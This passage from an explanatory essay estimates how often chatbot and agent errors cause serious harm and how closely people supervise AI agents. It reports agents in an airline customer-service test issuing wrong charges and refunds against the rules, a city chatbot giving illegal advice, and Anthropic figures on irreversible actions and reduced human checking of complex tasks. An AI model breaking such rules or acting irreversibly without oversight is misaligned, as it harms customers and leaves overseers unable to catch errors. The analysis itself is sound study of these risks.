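Most of the 800 may still do little harm, since many obscure questions are asked out of idle curiosity. If one in 1,000 led to a serious loss of health or money, the chatbot would cause one about every 1.25 million questions. The risk to each user would be small, but a service that answered a billion questions a week would cause 800 serious losses a week. There doesn't seem to be a public figure for chatbots, comparable to Waymo's crash rate per million miles, that could replace these guesses.

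The available evidence covers narrower tasks. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' tests, agents act as airline customer-service staff who can change bookings and issue refunds. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models in the study, from mid-2026, broke the rules much less often than older ones. But the test had only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations, so it provides little evidence about failures that happen once in 10,000 conversations. A passenger can at least check a refund against a bank statement. Rabanser and colleagues also mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A shop owner who didn't know the law had little chance of spotting that error.

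### Taking away the person who checks

Premise 5 is false for a casual chat and for code that a programmer tests before using. It is much more plausible for a medical answer that the patient can't judge, and for an agent that moves money or changes live software with nobody watching. The same model can be used in either kind of situation, depending on what people let it do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) roughly indicates how often each arrangement occurs. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using the company's models, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements from limited information, and some of the actions may have been tests. Still, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions, and if one in 1,000 of those went wrong, as in the first example, about eight mistakes would be impossible to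 undo.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many were probably still watching. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

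Across Anthropic's other customers, humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is impractical when a task has thousands of them. People therefore check complex tasks least, even though mistakes are probably most common there, and the same is true of rare questions in a chat.
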